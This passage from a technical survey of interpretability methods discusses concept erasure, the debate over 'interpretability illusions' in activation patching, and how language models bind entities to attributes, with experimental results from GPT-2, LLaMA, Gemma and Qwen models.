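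Side effects can differ between layers too. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses LEACE to erase three concepts at each of BERT's 12 layers. Erasing negation at layer 6 lowered accuracy from 59% to 45.7% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Erasing it at deeper layers slightly improved performance on this test on average, apparently because it removed misleading similarities between sentences at some layers.

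### Turning on an unused path

So far, we have assumed that the network uses the direction v. Researchers often find v by training, which can produce a direction that has a large effect but plays no part in the network's normal computation. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls this an interpretability illusion.

Two dimensions are enough to construct an example. Input A has the activation (1, 0) and input B has (−1, 0). The first coordinate distinguishes the two inputs, but no later layer uses it. The second coordinate affects the output, but it is 0 on both inputs.

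Now patch from A into B along v = (1, 1)/√2. The reading along v is 1/√2 for A and −1/√2 for B, a difference of √2. The patch adds √2 · v = (1, 1) to B's activation:

(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second coordinate is now 1, so the output changes through a path that was inactive for both inputs. Patching either coordinate alone has no effect, because no later layer uses the first, and the second is the same for both inputs. Copying A's whole activation into B also has no effect.

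Deleting v is no safer. Projecting out v turns (1, 0) into (½, −½) and (−1, 0) into (−½, ½). The second coordinate was 0 for both inputs, but now its sign differs between them. The ablation has made the output depend on information that the network had been ignoring. Makelov and colleagues note that their reasoning extends to interventions of the form x − (v·x)v.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in GPT-2 Small on the IOI task. Heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and the name mover heads use this signal to attend to the other name. The MLP of layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but contributes little to the task. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it produces a chosen change in the output. They searched for the name-order signal in the MLP's 3,072 neurons and, for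 comparison, in the residual stream after layer 8.

The MLP's output matrix maps 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its input have no effect on anything later in the model. The learned direction was therefore split into a part that affects the matrix's output and a part that doesn't. For the residual stream, this split was approximated using what three name movers read. The table shows how much of the logit gap between the right and wrong names each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the wrong name had the higher logit on average.

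| What they patched | MLP of layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that later computation reads | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the part that it ignores | 0% | 13.9% |

In the MLP, most of the effect disappears without the ignored part, as in the two-dimensional example. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so the effect doesn't depend on anything the MLP has learned about names. But in the residual stream, the learned direction keeps most of its effect without the ignored part.

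### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that don't affect the next layer, so even a correct direction can have a large part with no effect there.

Their main example is Makelov and colleagues' own toy network. It turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, which is x. The third value carries the signal. Makelov and colleagues call the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 illusory, though patching along it has the same effect on the output as patching the third value.

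Wu and colleagues apply the test to the third value's direction, (0, 0, 1). It splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along the full direction changes the output to 5. Patching along only (0, 0.4, 0.2) changes it to 1.8, which is 20% of the full effect. So the test appears to reject the correct answer.

This result depends on leaving (0, 0.4, 0.2) at its length of about 0.45, whereas patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1. If the vector is rescaled to length 1, the patch turns (1, 0, 1) into (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 5, the full effect. Wu and colleagues mention in a footnote that Makelov and colleagues' code makes this correction. Wu and colleagues expect the correction to increase the discrepancy, but in this network it removes the discrepancy.

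Even with this correction, the test can't tell the two directions apart in this network, because the illusory direction has the same readable part and so also keeps its full effect and passes. This supports Wu and colleagues' broader point that the test can't settle the question alone. Makelov and colleagues concede that rotating the toy network's hidden layer makes the illusory direction look like the correct one. Their argument about GPT-2 relies on treating MLP layers and attention heads as separate units, and on the evidence that this MLP does little for the task.

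Wu and colleagues also object that the MLP patch flipped only 4.2% of predictions, which they read as a failure to find any structure. They warn that the logit measure can exaggerate an effect. If the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the measure drops by about 50%, although the answer hasn't changed. The warning is fair, but it describes this experiment poorly, because the normal gap was about 3.5 logits and the patch removed roughly 1.6. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that three components with that effect would be enough to change the answer.

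Wu and colleagues raise a stronger objection to a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues trained directions to replace one remembered fact with another, such as the location of a landmark. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may simply make the model return the other prompt's answer, and would probably fail on other facts.

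Makelov and colleagues show that a trained patch can produce the desired output without showing how the network normally produces it. Wu and colleagues show that a direction isn't false just because part of it is ignored. The IOI experiments by Wu and colleagues agree with the original numbers, with about 70% of predictions matched in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, so the dispute is mostly about interpretation.

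An intervention can be highly accurate and still have this problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe trained interventions that join two unrelated directions, one that distinguishes the inputs and another that steers the output. For example, a patch could make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb is singular or plural, although English has no such rule. They found such features in experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations. The steering direction is active in normal runs, unlike in Makelov and colleagues' example, so checking for a dormant path would not detect the problem.

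### When a part does more than the whole

Copying the whole activation provides a baseline that requires no training. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, when the output responds approximately linearly, splitting an activation into perpendicular pieces and patching each one separately produces changes that sum to the change from copying the whole activation. One piece can therefore have a larger effect than the whole activation only if the remaining pieces push the output in the opposite direction.

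In the two-dimensional example, patching along (1, 1)/√2 raises the second coordinate by 1, and patching along the perpendicular direction (1, −1)/√2 lowers it by 1. These changes add up to 0, which matches the effect of copying the whole activation.

Tanyel and Ayvaz trained distributed alignment search (DAS) with cross-entropy, a standard loss that keeps falling as the effect grows. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, patching one learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the loss, to train the direction to match the effect of replacing the input.

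Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream because all updates to a position pass through it. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows this advice and also chooses subspaces that share little information, rather than those with the largest effect. But Tanyel and Ayvaz found the excess effect in the residual stream itself, which weakens this common safeguard. Even the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine has a larger effect than the whole, at 140.7% against 123.6%. That direction may still be genuine, but its extra effect isn't additional evidence that it is.

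### Controls for a removal

As with circuits, a removal needs to be compared with a random deletion. Belrose and colleagues deleted random subspaces with as many dimensions as the part-of-speech subspace, and LLaMA 7B's loss stayed at 0.69. But a random direction may carry little of the activation, so this comparison is easy to pass. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* uses a stricter control that matches the deletion's energy as well as its number of dimensions.

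Comparing two methods of erasing part of speech from LLaMA 7B also suggests that erasure can damage other features. SAL, the older method, can provide the same linear guarantee as LEACE but doesn't adjust for correlations between features. It raised the model's loss to 3.24, compared with 1.73 for LEACE. Belrose and colleagues attribute the difference to damage to other features, and conclude that SAL alone would have made part of speech seem more important than it is.

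Tests on unrelated behaviour can show whether removing a feature damaged anything else. In *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, the BERT erasures passed 8 of 11 checks that removing each concept affected the right tasks. When a concept and a task are correlated, some loss may be unavoidable with plain LEACE. SPLINCE, a variant described in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, keeps LEACE's linear guarantee but preserves the covariance between the activations and the task's labels.

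A researcher also has to train new probes after the removal. An old probe may fail only because it relies on the deleted direction, while the same information remains elsewhere. The new probes should include nonlinear ones and cover the edited site, other positions and later layers. If the aim was to remove Bob's country and keep Alice's, probes at the last position should no longer recover Bob's country but should still recover Alice's, and the model's answers should show the same pattern.

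## How do language models mark which positions concern the same entity?

To delete Bob's country while keeping Alice's, a researcher needs to know how the model links each person to a country. According to Feng and Steinhardt, the model answers a question about Bob by finding the country whose tag, or binding ID, matches his. Later studies also find some kind of matching, but they differ on what the tags consist of and how much the model relies on them.

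### One tag for each pair

In Feng and Steinhardt's main task, CAPITALS, the prompt states that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand, then asks which city one of them lives in. To answer for Bob, the model has to link him to Thailand and recall that its capital is Bangkok. Most of the experiments used LLaMA-30B, which has about 30 billion parameters.

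The experimenters replaced one token's activations at every layer with those from a prompt with other names and countries. For a name, they also replaced the activations of the token right after it. They froze the rest of the context at its original values because later tokens read from earlier ones. Without freezing, a new activation at "France" would also have changed the activations at "Bob" and "Thailand", making it unclear which token had altered the answer. The experiments therefore locate finished tags but don't show how the model makes them. An ordinary ablation lets later tokens change, so damage to Alice's tag could spread to Bob's.

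If the model uses such tags, replacing one country should not disturb the pairing, a property that Feng and Steinhardt call factorizability. They overwrote "France" with the first country from another prompt. The model then favoured the new country's capital for Alice and still answered correctly for Bob. When they replaced Alice as well, the model linked the new name to the new country, and it gave all the answers nearly equal probabilities for a question about Alice.

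The tags should also work wherever their tokens appear, a property Feng and Steinhardt call position independence. LLaMA applies position information in every attention layer instead of storing it in the residual stream, so an experimenter can change a token's apparent position without altering its activation. Swapping the apparent positions of the two names changed almost nothing. Swapping those of the countries had a small effect, because whichever country appeared later became more probable for both people. Feng and Steinhardt treat this as a bias towards later text and correct for it in their accuracy figures, which seems reasonable because the effect doesn't depend on who lives where.

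They then tested whether the model simply adds the tag to the content:

Γ_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

Γ_E(e, k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

Γ_A(a, k) is the activation at attribute a (here a country) in pair k. It is the sum of f_A(a), which represents the country, and b_A(k), which is the tag. The second equation gives the corresponding sum for an entity e, here a person. The two tags of a pair, b_E(k) and b_A(k), can be different vectors, as long as the model can match them.

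No activation contains a tag by itself, so Feng and Steinhardt could estimate only the differences between tags. They averaged the activations of the second country over 500 samples, to cancel out the effect of which country was named, and subtracted the same average for the first country. Adding this difference to the activation for "France" and subtracting it from the one for "Thailand" should swap their tags without changing the countries.

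### Changing one end or both

The table shows how often the model still answered according to the original pairing after such swaps. Tags 0 and 1 stand for the first and second pair.

| Tags swapped | Alice | France | Bob | Thailand | Accuracy for Alice | Accuracy for Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| People | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
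| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Random vectors of the same length left accuracy at 0.97 or above, so the size of the disturbance can't explain the result.

The model's answers depend only on which tags match. Swapping the tags on either the two people or the two cities gives Alice's city to Bob and Bob's to Alice, while swapping both pairs restores the original answers. For Alice, each single swap causes a drop of 0.99 and the two together cause a drop of 0.02, so the interaction is 0.02 − 0.99 − 0.99 = −1.96. If the swaps instead disrupted two steps that were each necessary, the interaction would be about −0.99. A researcher who changed all four tags at once, perhaps by intervening on a head that helps to write them at every position, could see almost no effect and conclude that the tags do nothing.

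Changing only one of the two tokens also cannot identify the tag. If changing "France" alone breaks the answer, that token held something the model compares with something at "Alice". It could be an arbitrary number, the order in which the pairs appeared, or the name "Alice". The model could use different tags and give the same answers, as long as the tags at the two tokens still matched.

It is also hard to erase one pair's tag without affecting other pairs. Feng and Steinhardt removed the binding information by giving the second pair the first pair's tags, and accuracy fell to chance. They edited only Bob and his country, but Alice's tag then matched two countries, so the edit also affected questions about her.

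### Tags that follow the order of mention

Feng and Steinhardt found that the tags are points in a continuous space. When they mixed tags in various proportions in LLaMA-13B, most of the mixtures worked as new tags. The model confused two pairs when their tags were close together and answered reliably when the tags were far apart.

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that one direction in this kind of space tracks the order of mention. Their prompts list seven boxes, as in "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", and end with "Box Z contains the". They collected the activation at the box's letter in this last phrase and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, the activations lay along the main direction in the order the boxes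 were mentioned.

They then moved the activation for the first box along this direction in equal steps. One step made the model answer "stone", the content of the second box, and two steps made it answer "map", the content of the third. Across 1,000 prompts per dataset, each object's score peaked at roughly the number of steps that matched its place in the list. Some steps skipped an object or repeated one, as one would expect if each place occupies a range along the direction instead of a single point.

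Order of mention is easy to confuse with token position, because boxes mentioned later also have higher position numbers. Dai and colleagues separated the two by adding filler such as "I will find out that" before the list. The activation's place along the direction correlated strongly with order of mention and hardly at all with the length of the filler. They also padded some prompts with a repeated dummy sentence so that boxes from different places in the list had the same token position, and the activations were still arranged by order of mention.

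This is compatible with position independence. Feng and Steinhardt changed a token's apparent position after the model had computed its activation, so a record of "second in the list" in that activation would have survived the change. When a prompt gives each entity one attribute, the number of an entity-attribute pair is the same as its place in the order.

Order may still be only an input to binding. When Dai and colleagues rewrote the prompts so that the objects and boxes were scattered around, with no object in any box, the model encoded order almost as strongly. They also edited only the box in the final phrase, so their experiments show how tags are arranged there but not what the model compares them with in the list.

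### What longer lists require

Two or three pairs are not a hard test of a tag based on order. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) used lists of 20 groups to compare three ways a model could retrieve an answer. They tested nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on two tasks, and tested two of those models on ten tasks.

A shorter list illustrates their method. The original prompt is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", followed by a question about what Tim loves. The donor prompt is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", followed by a question about Ann. They copied the residual stream at the donor's last token into the original run, just before the layers that retrieve the answer. The new answer depends on what information the copied residual stream contained.

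| What the last token carries | Value in the donor | Answer from the original list |
|---|---|---|
| The place in the list (positional) | Second | Jam |
| The entity in the question (lexical) | Ann | Ale |
| A pointer to the answer (reflexive) | Pie | Pie |
| Nothing that affects retrieval | None | Tea |

In Gemma-2-2B, a group's place in the list almost entirely determined the answer when the group was near the beginning or end. In the middle, place accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many of the other answers came from neighbouring groups, as if the model represented that place only approximately.

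The other two mechanisms compensate, and which one the model uses depends on the answer's position within its group. In "Tim loves tea", the token "tea" comes after "Tim" and can carry information about him, so the model can use his name to answer what Tim loves. This doesn't work for the question of who loves tea, because "Tim" comes before "tea" and can't carry information about it. The model then relies more on a pointer to the answer.

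A patch that makes the model say "pie" could carry either a pointer to "pie" or the answer itself. To distinguish these, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used donors whose answer, such as "cod", didn't occur in the original list. Patching before retrieval no longer produced the donor's answer, but patching one layer later did. So the earlier activation held a pointer whose target was missing from the original list, and the later one held the answer. The second patch also rules out the possibility that the model can't output an answer missing from its list.

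They combined the three mechanisms in a formula for the score of group i:

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; p, σ²) + w_lex · [i = l] + w_ref · [i = r]

Here p, l and r are the groups favoured by the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms. N is a bell curve centred on p whose width σ varies with p, and each square bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The weights come from a fit to patching results from Gemma-2-2B on one task. The formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.44 for a rule that always picks the group at place p.

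The strict positional rule's score of 0.44 understates how useful position is. A rule that assigns equal probability to every group scores 0.50, so the strict rule scores low mainly because it puts all its probability on one group. The bell curve alone reaches a similarity of 0.69 to 0.84, depending on the answer's place in its group, far better than the lexical or the reflexive term alone. The target values are averages over 150 interventions for each combination of places, so 0.95 doesn't mean that the formula predicts individual answers that well.

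These results show a limit on what Feng and Steinhardt's mean interventions can detect. Averaging over samples removes particular names, so it would also remove a tag that consists of a name. This can't have mattered much in their short prompts, because swapping the averaged tags reversed nearly every answer. But in the middle of a long list, the model may still link Bob to his country through his name after his place in the list is erased. That link requires the token for his country to carry information about Bob as well, so one position then records two entities.

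### When two boxes swap contents

Entities in a list keep the same attributes throughout, but Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied prompts in which the attributes change. They told the model that Box R holds a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy, instructed it to swap the items of two boxes, and asked what one of them contains. If R and S are swapped, the correct answer for Box R is the sock.

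The model could update all its tags when it processes the sentence about the swap, so that R now matches the sock. It could also leave the original pairs alone and redirect the search when it processes the question. Patching favoured the second account in Gemma2-9B. Information about the object's identity reached the answer directly from where the prompt first mentioned the object, while information about the boxes passed through the sentence about the swap and the question.

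Oh and Demberg also patched the full stop after the swap and then asked about each of the three boxes. If the model had stored the complete new arrangement there, all three answers should have followed the patch. Only the answer for the box named in the original question clearly did. Patching the colon just before the answer had a stronger effect on all three answers. Some information about the swap is therefore present at the full stop, but the model seems to do most of the processing at the end.

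They used path patching to find the heads responsible, then mean-ablated all other heads. Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the correct object scores highest among the candidates.

| Model | Heads kept | Full model | Circuit | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 38 of 672 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.34 |
| Gemma3-12B | 83 of 768 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 42 of 672 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
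| Llama3.1-8B | 40 of 1,024 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

The Gemma2-9B circuit is less complete than its accuracy makes it look. Its average lead for the correct object was 2.76 logits, compared with 8.87 in the full model.

One group of heads in the circuit determines which position in the list to attend to. When Oh and Demberg gave these heads the attention pattern from a prompt that required a different position, the object at that position gained 6.79 logits. When the other prompt differed only in its objects, the new object gained 0.26 logits, so the heads pass on a location rather than an object.

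They used this group to test matching inside the heads by shifting the tag in the query at the last position, in the keys at earlier positions, or in both. The first measure below is the change in the log ratio of attention between the wrong pair and the right one. The second is the change in the logit gap in favour of the wrong object.

| What they shifted | Gemma2-9B, attention | Gemma2-9B, logits | Llama3.1-8B, attention | Llama3.1-8B, logits |
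|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 2.66 | 4.25 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| Keys at boxes and objects | 2.08 | 3.51 | 1.20 | 2.92 |
| Query and keys | −0.12 | 1.57 | 0.98 | 1.05 |
| Random direction | −0.28 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 1.02 |

In Gemma2-9B, relabelling both sides cancels the change in attention, as it should if these heads match tags, but part of the change in the logits remains. In Llama3.1-8B, shifting the query has no more effect than the random control, and shifting both sides leaves attention on the wrong pair, although the logits return to the level of the control. Gemma3-12B shows the same pattern as Gemma2-9B, but too weakly to add much evidence. The four models may all redirect the search, but the evidence for matching between queries and keys comes mostly from one of them.

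Attention can also change without changing the answer. Shifting only the keys at the box names changed Gemma2-9B's attention by 1.92 but its logits by only 0.04. Shifting only the keys at the objects changed its attention by 2.25 and its logits by 4.35.

After a swap, the positions of Box R's original contents no longer matter for Box R. The sock, which is now in Box R, still carries the tag it received with Box S, and the model reaches it from R through the sentence about the swap. Ablating the tokens that first describe Box R would therefore miss the sock.

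### One pronoun for two people

A pronoun such as "them" can refer to several previously mentioned entities at once, so a tag for a single entity isn't enough. In *A Circuit for Plural Reference*, Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2026) examined how models choose between a singular and a plural pronoun. After "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at", a plural pronoun is likely. With "bike" in place of "sister", the model should prefer "her", since people don't usually wave at bikes.

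They generated 300 prefixes of each kind, kept the plural ones for which the model did predict a plural pronoun, and patched activations from the "bike" version into the "sister" version. A head matters if the patch lowers the probability of the plural pronoun. In Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, they described three kinds of heads:

- Pronoun selection heads, in layer 23, run at the last token and attend to the people to whom the pronoun will refer. For "Mary and her sister" they attend to both, and more to the sister. For "Mary and her bike" they attend to Mary.
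- Plurality formation heads, in earlier layers, supply the selection heads with information about the group. The strongest of them, in layer 17, attends to the whole phrase "Mary and her sister" but stops at "her" when the next word is "bike".
- A pronoun interpretation head, in layer 13, links pronouns already in the text to their antecedents, such as "he" to "John". If the prompt continues with "them", the head attends from there to the whole phrase.

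The word that joins the two people also matters. When "with" replaced "and", the layer-17 head put almost no attention on the second person, and the model was less likely to use a plural pronoun. People show the same pattern in psycholinguistic experiments. Both people and the models also tended to avoid a plural pronoun for two dissimilar things.

The patches show that these heads affect the pronoun, but Dang and colleagues infer what the heads do mainly from their attention, and the box-name result in Gemma2-9B shows that attention is an uncertain guide. "Sister" and "bike" also differ in more than whether they suit a plural. A patch might carry the information that a bike is not a living thing, without representing a group. Their second corrupted prompt, which replaces "and" with "with", is less open to this objection. They didn't look for binding IDs, so it is unknown whether the model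 gives the pair a new tag or collects the two existing ones.

Plurals matter for ablation because one position can depend on two people, and one head can handle both in a single step. Blocking attention from the last token to "sister" would remove the sister from the group and might also change the pronoun that refers to Mary.

### Which networks learn to use tags

Pretrained models have seen too much text for anyone to tell why they use tags, so Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained networks from scratch on artificial data they could control. In their binding task, the network reads two pairs and a query, such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", and should output "tall". The actual prompts use arbitrary tokens, with new pairings in each prompt.

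The researchers averaged the activations at the query separately for prompts that ask about the first pair and prompts that ask about the second. They then subtracted one average from the activations at the query and added the other, testing this on entities not used to compute the averages. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the network now gives the other pair's attribute.

The flip rate of a transformer the size of GPT-2 Small was 100% with varied data. It fell to 44% when every token appeared in training only as an entity or only as an attribute. It was 23% with a vocabulary of 5 tokens and at or near 100% with all larger vocabularies. A network of only MLP layers, without attention, also reached 100%.

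In a companion task, a network gave correct answers without such a mechanism. The network saw three tokens in the pattern ABA or ABB and had to complete another example with the same pattern. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, it solved new examples while the flip rate was still 5%, and the rate rose sharply only after much longer training. With ten rules instead of two, the rate was 95% at the same vocabulary size. Li and Webb conclude that diverse data, more than the transformer's design, leads networks to represent roles separately from particular tokens.

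The evidence is strong for roles but weaker for binding IDs. The binding prompts always have five tokens in the same arrangement, so the tag for the second pair may only direct the model to the fourth token. Li and Webb didn't repeat the test of position independence that would rule this out. The problem is clearer in the MLP network, which has no separate stream for each position, so the intervention has to act on its whole hidden state. A flipped answer there shows that one vector can redirect the answer from one pair to the other, but not that the entity and its attribute carry matching tags.

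The fall to 44% may also have more than one cause. In their experiments on restricted roles, Li and Webb measured flips on prompts in which former entities served as attributes and former attributes served as entities. A network that can't handle such prompts can't flip to the right alternative, whatever mechanism it uses on familiar prompts.

### From templates to ordinary text

All these prompts are short or repetitive, and most names and attributes are single tokens. The strongest reason to expect tags in other kinds of prompts is that the tags transfer between tasks. Feng and Steinhardt erased the tags in CAPITALS prompts with three pairs, where chance is 0.33, and inserted tag differences they had measured elsewhere.

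| Source of the tags | Accuracy on CAPITALS |
|---|---|
| CAPITALS itself | 0.88 |
| Both people first, then both countries | 0.87 |
| People and foods | 0.80 |
| Colours and shapes | 0.71 |
| People and one-sentence biographies | 0.47 |
| Random vectors | 0.31 |

The second row rules out the possibility that the tags only mark words in the same sentence. The model can also use the tags in a further step of reasoning. In another test, the prompt added facts such as the favourite colour of "the person living in Paris" and asked for Alice's favourite colour. LLaMA-65B answered 73% to 79% of these questions correctly without a swap, nearly as many after a swap at both ends, and only 24% to 28% after a swap at one end.

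The biographies are closest to ordinary text and gave the weakest transfer. Replacing a person's activation worked, but replacing the activation for a biography didn't, because a biography's information is spread over many tokens. Real descriptions of people are usually like this too, so an experimenter who wants to move or remove an attribute described this way has no single token to edit.

Models don't always use tags, even in simple prompts. Feng and Steinhardt tested multiple-choice questions that pair the letters A and C with the options "Positive" and "Negative". They replaced the activations at the last token of "Negative" and the space after it with those from a prompt that gave this option the other letter. The tokens and the option's place in the list were the same in both prompts, so a binding ID would have been the same too. Yet the replacement almost completely changed the answer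 of Tulu-13B, a model trained to follow instructions. They conclude that the model stores the letter directly at the option.

The mixture of mechanisms changes when the groups in a list are far apart. Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted filler sentences such as "this is a known fact" between the groups, up to 500 tokens at a time. In Gemma-2-2B, the mixture stayed much the same as the text grew tenfold. With about 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical mechanism was weaker, and a group's place in the list was nearly useless for groups in the first half, except the first one. They suggest that this may help explain why language models often overlook information in the middle of long texts.

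The filler contained no entities for the model to track, which makes it easier than a news article, where people reappear under different names and pronouns and each person has several attributes, some of which change. The tests with swaps and plural pronouns each cover one of these complications, in fixed sentences. The experiments support the general claim that language models can retrieve an attribute by matching it to an entity, but they don't establish which tag a model uses for a particular person in a particular article. A researcher who wants to ablate only Bob in an article would have to test for order, name and pointer again on that text.

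## Can two entities recorded at one position be separated?

When a language model processes "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", the tokens of the second sentence can hold information about Alice as well as Bob. Ablating those tokens may therefore remove information about Alice too, unless a researcher can separate it from the information about Bob within a single vector.

In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) studied how far two entities recorded at one position can be separated, mainly using the language model Qwen3-32B. They found that, at a single token, the model records the person the token describes and the previous person along different directions. The model uses its record of the previous person for some questions but apparently not for others.

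### A probe with several slots

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from activations. An ordinary probe for traits has two right answers at Bob's tokens, "tall" for Alice and "cool" for Bob. Training a separate probe for each person at each position removes this ambiguity, but it doesn't show whether the model records "the previous person is tall" in the same way everywhere.

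Bogdan and Lindsey's multi-slot probe has a few linear classifiers, called slots, that all positions share. For each person, a router learns which slot to use at each position. The researchers don't decide in advance what each slot represents. If the model organizes people by role, the router might use one slot for Bob's trait at Bob's own tokens and another at Carol's tokens, where Carol takes the slot that Bob had.

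The probe was trained on 10,000 prompts, each describing eight people. Each person has one of 15 traits, so guessing would be right 6.7% of the time. The descriptions convey a trait through behaviour, such as going over conversations again hours later. The probe reads the activations at the full stops. The table shows its accuracy, averaged over people and positions.

| Model | 1 slot | 2 slots | 3 slots | 4 slots |
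|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 29.7% | 47.0% | 54.2% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28.7% | 44.1% | 49.7% | 50.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 29.7% | 46.6% | 51.0% | 51.0% |

Most of the gain comes from the second slot. In Qwen3-32B, the router used one slot for the person being described (the current-entity slot) and another for the person described just before (the prior-entity slot). The remaining slots mostly covered people further back and the first person in the list, whose trait stayed readable throughout. The classifier weights of the current-entity and prior-entity slots were almost uncorrelated (r = .11).

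Bogdan and Lindsey found the same pattern when they trained a separate probe for each person at each of 32 positions, so sharing the classifiers did not create it. Accuracy was high for the current person, lower for the previous one, and much lower for most people before that. The current and prior slots also appeared when a user and an assistant took turns describing people. The other slots were less stable and differed between models and prompt formats.

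The low correlation suggests that a researcher could delete Alice's trait from Bob's tokens and leave Bob's trait intact. If the model's own directions for the two traits overlapped only as much as the probe's weights do, projecting out Alice's would weaken Bob's by about 1% (0.11²). But later layers may read different directions from those the probe uses, so only an intervention can show whether the two records are separate in the model's own computation.

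### Questions that use the record of the previous person

Bogdan and Lindsey ran four such tests, using lists that described six people and included "Alice is tall. Bob is cool. Carol is funny. David is brave." They wrote the start of the model's answer so that the next token would be a name, "yes" or "no".

One question was who came after Alice in the list. The answer is Bob, but it becomes David if Alice and Carol swap places. Bogdan and Lindsey took the activations at Bob's and David's sentences from the swapped list and patched them into the model's run on the original list at every layer. The two sentences have the same words in both lists, and only the people before them differ. The patch shifted the model's answer from Bob towards David, so the model uses information at a person's tokens about who came before them.

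Patching only the keys, which determine where attention goes, had a larger effect than patching only the values, which determine what it retrieves. This is consistent with the last token attending to a position marked "the previous person is Alice" and retrieving the name there. However, the patch moved everything at those tokens that depends on the previous person, so it doesn't show that the model uses the particular directions the probe found. The question also depends on Alice's name, whereas the probe decoded traits.

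Bogdan and Lindsey also asked the model whether any neighbours in the list had opposite traits. None did, and they tried to make the model report a conflict by changing only the record of Alice at the token "cool". Patching in the activation of "cool" from a list in which Alice is uncool wouldn't have worked, because along with her trait it might also have included the model's conclusion that she and Bob conflict. A "yes" could then have come from that conclusion instead of from her trait.

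They therefore used steering, which adds a vector to an activation while the model runs. From 1,000 lists with randomly assigned traits, they computed v(x), the average activation at a trait token when the previous person has trait x. The averaging largely cancels out the current person's trait, as well as any conflict, because the traits are paired at random. At "cool", they then added

0.1 · [v(uncool) − v(tall)]

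Adding the vector removes some of the record that the previous person is tall and adds a record that the previous person is uncool. Any disturbance might make the model say "yes" more often, so the researchers also subtracted the vector. Adding it raised the score for "yes" and subtracting it lowered the score, as expected if the model uses the record.

The steering worked when Bogdan and Lindsey applied it to the input of the MLP layers, but not when they applied it to the keys and values. They conclude that MLP layers at Bob's token compare the two records, and that the comparison doesn't rely on later positions retrieving Alice's trait from his token.

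They chose the factor of 0.1 after trying stronger steering, which seemed to destroy the record of Bob's own trait, so that the model would output that his trait was unknown. This observation comes from informal inspection, but it matters for ablation because two records can be nearly uncorrelated in a probe and still interfere when a researcher changes one by a large amount.

### Questions that seem to ignore it

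Bogdan and Lindsey tested whether the model can use the copy of Alice's trait to report that a trait is present. They gave the model a list in which nobody is tall, asked whether anyone is tall, and patched in activations from a list where Alice is tall. Patching Alice's tokens made the model favour "yes", but patching Bob's tokens, which carry the copy, had virtually no effect.

This is a fairly strong null result. No other description mentions "tall", so the patched copy had no competing record of a tall person. If the copy were sufficient for a "yes", the answer should have shifted. The accuracies in the table come from longer descriptions, so the copy might be weak in these lists. But patching Bob's and David's tokens changed the answer about who came next, so these short sentences carry usable information about the previous person.

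For the other retrieval question, the model had to name the tall character. Alice is tall and Carol is funny in one list, and their traits are swapped in the other. Patching Alice's and Carol's tokens from the swapped list changed the answer, but patching Bob's and David's didn't.

This result is harder to interpret because the original records were still in place. Alice's own tokens still linked her to "tall", while the patched copy at David's tokens linked "tall" to Carol. The model may never use the copies to retrieve a name, or it may use the originals whenever the two conflict. Changing only one of two redundant records may not reveal that it works as a backup.

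To decide between these explanations, a researcher could remove the traits from Alice's and Carol's own tokens and check whether the model can still answer from the copies. A researcher could also patch a copy of "Alice is tall" into Bob's tokens in a list without a tall person, then ask the model for the tall person's name. Bogdan and Lindsey mention that steering along the prior-entity directions also had no effect when the model had to recite the whole list, but the traits were still available at their original tokens in that test too.

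### Information that is available but not used

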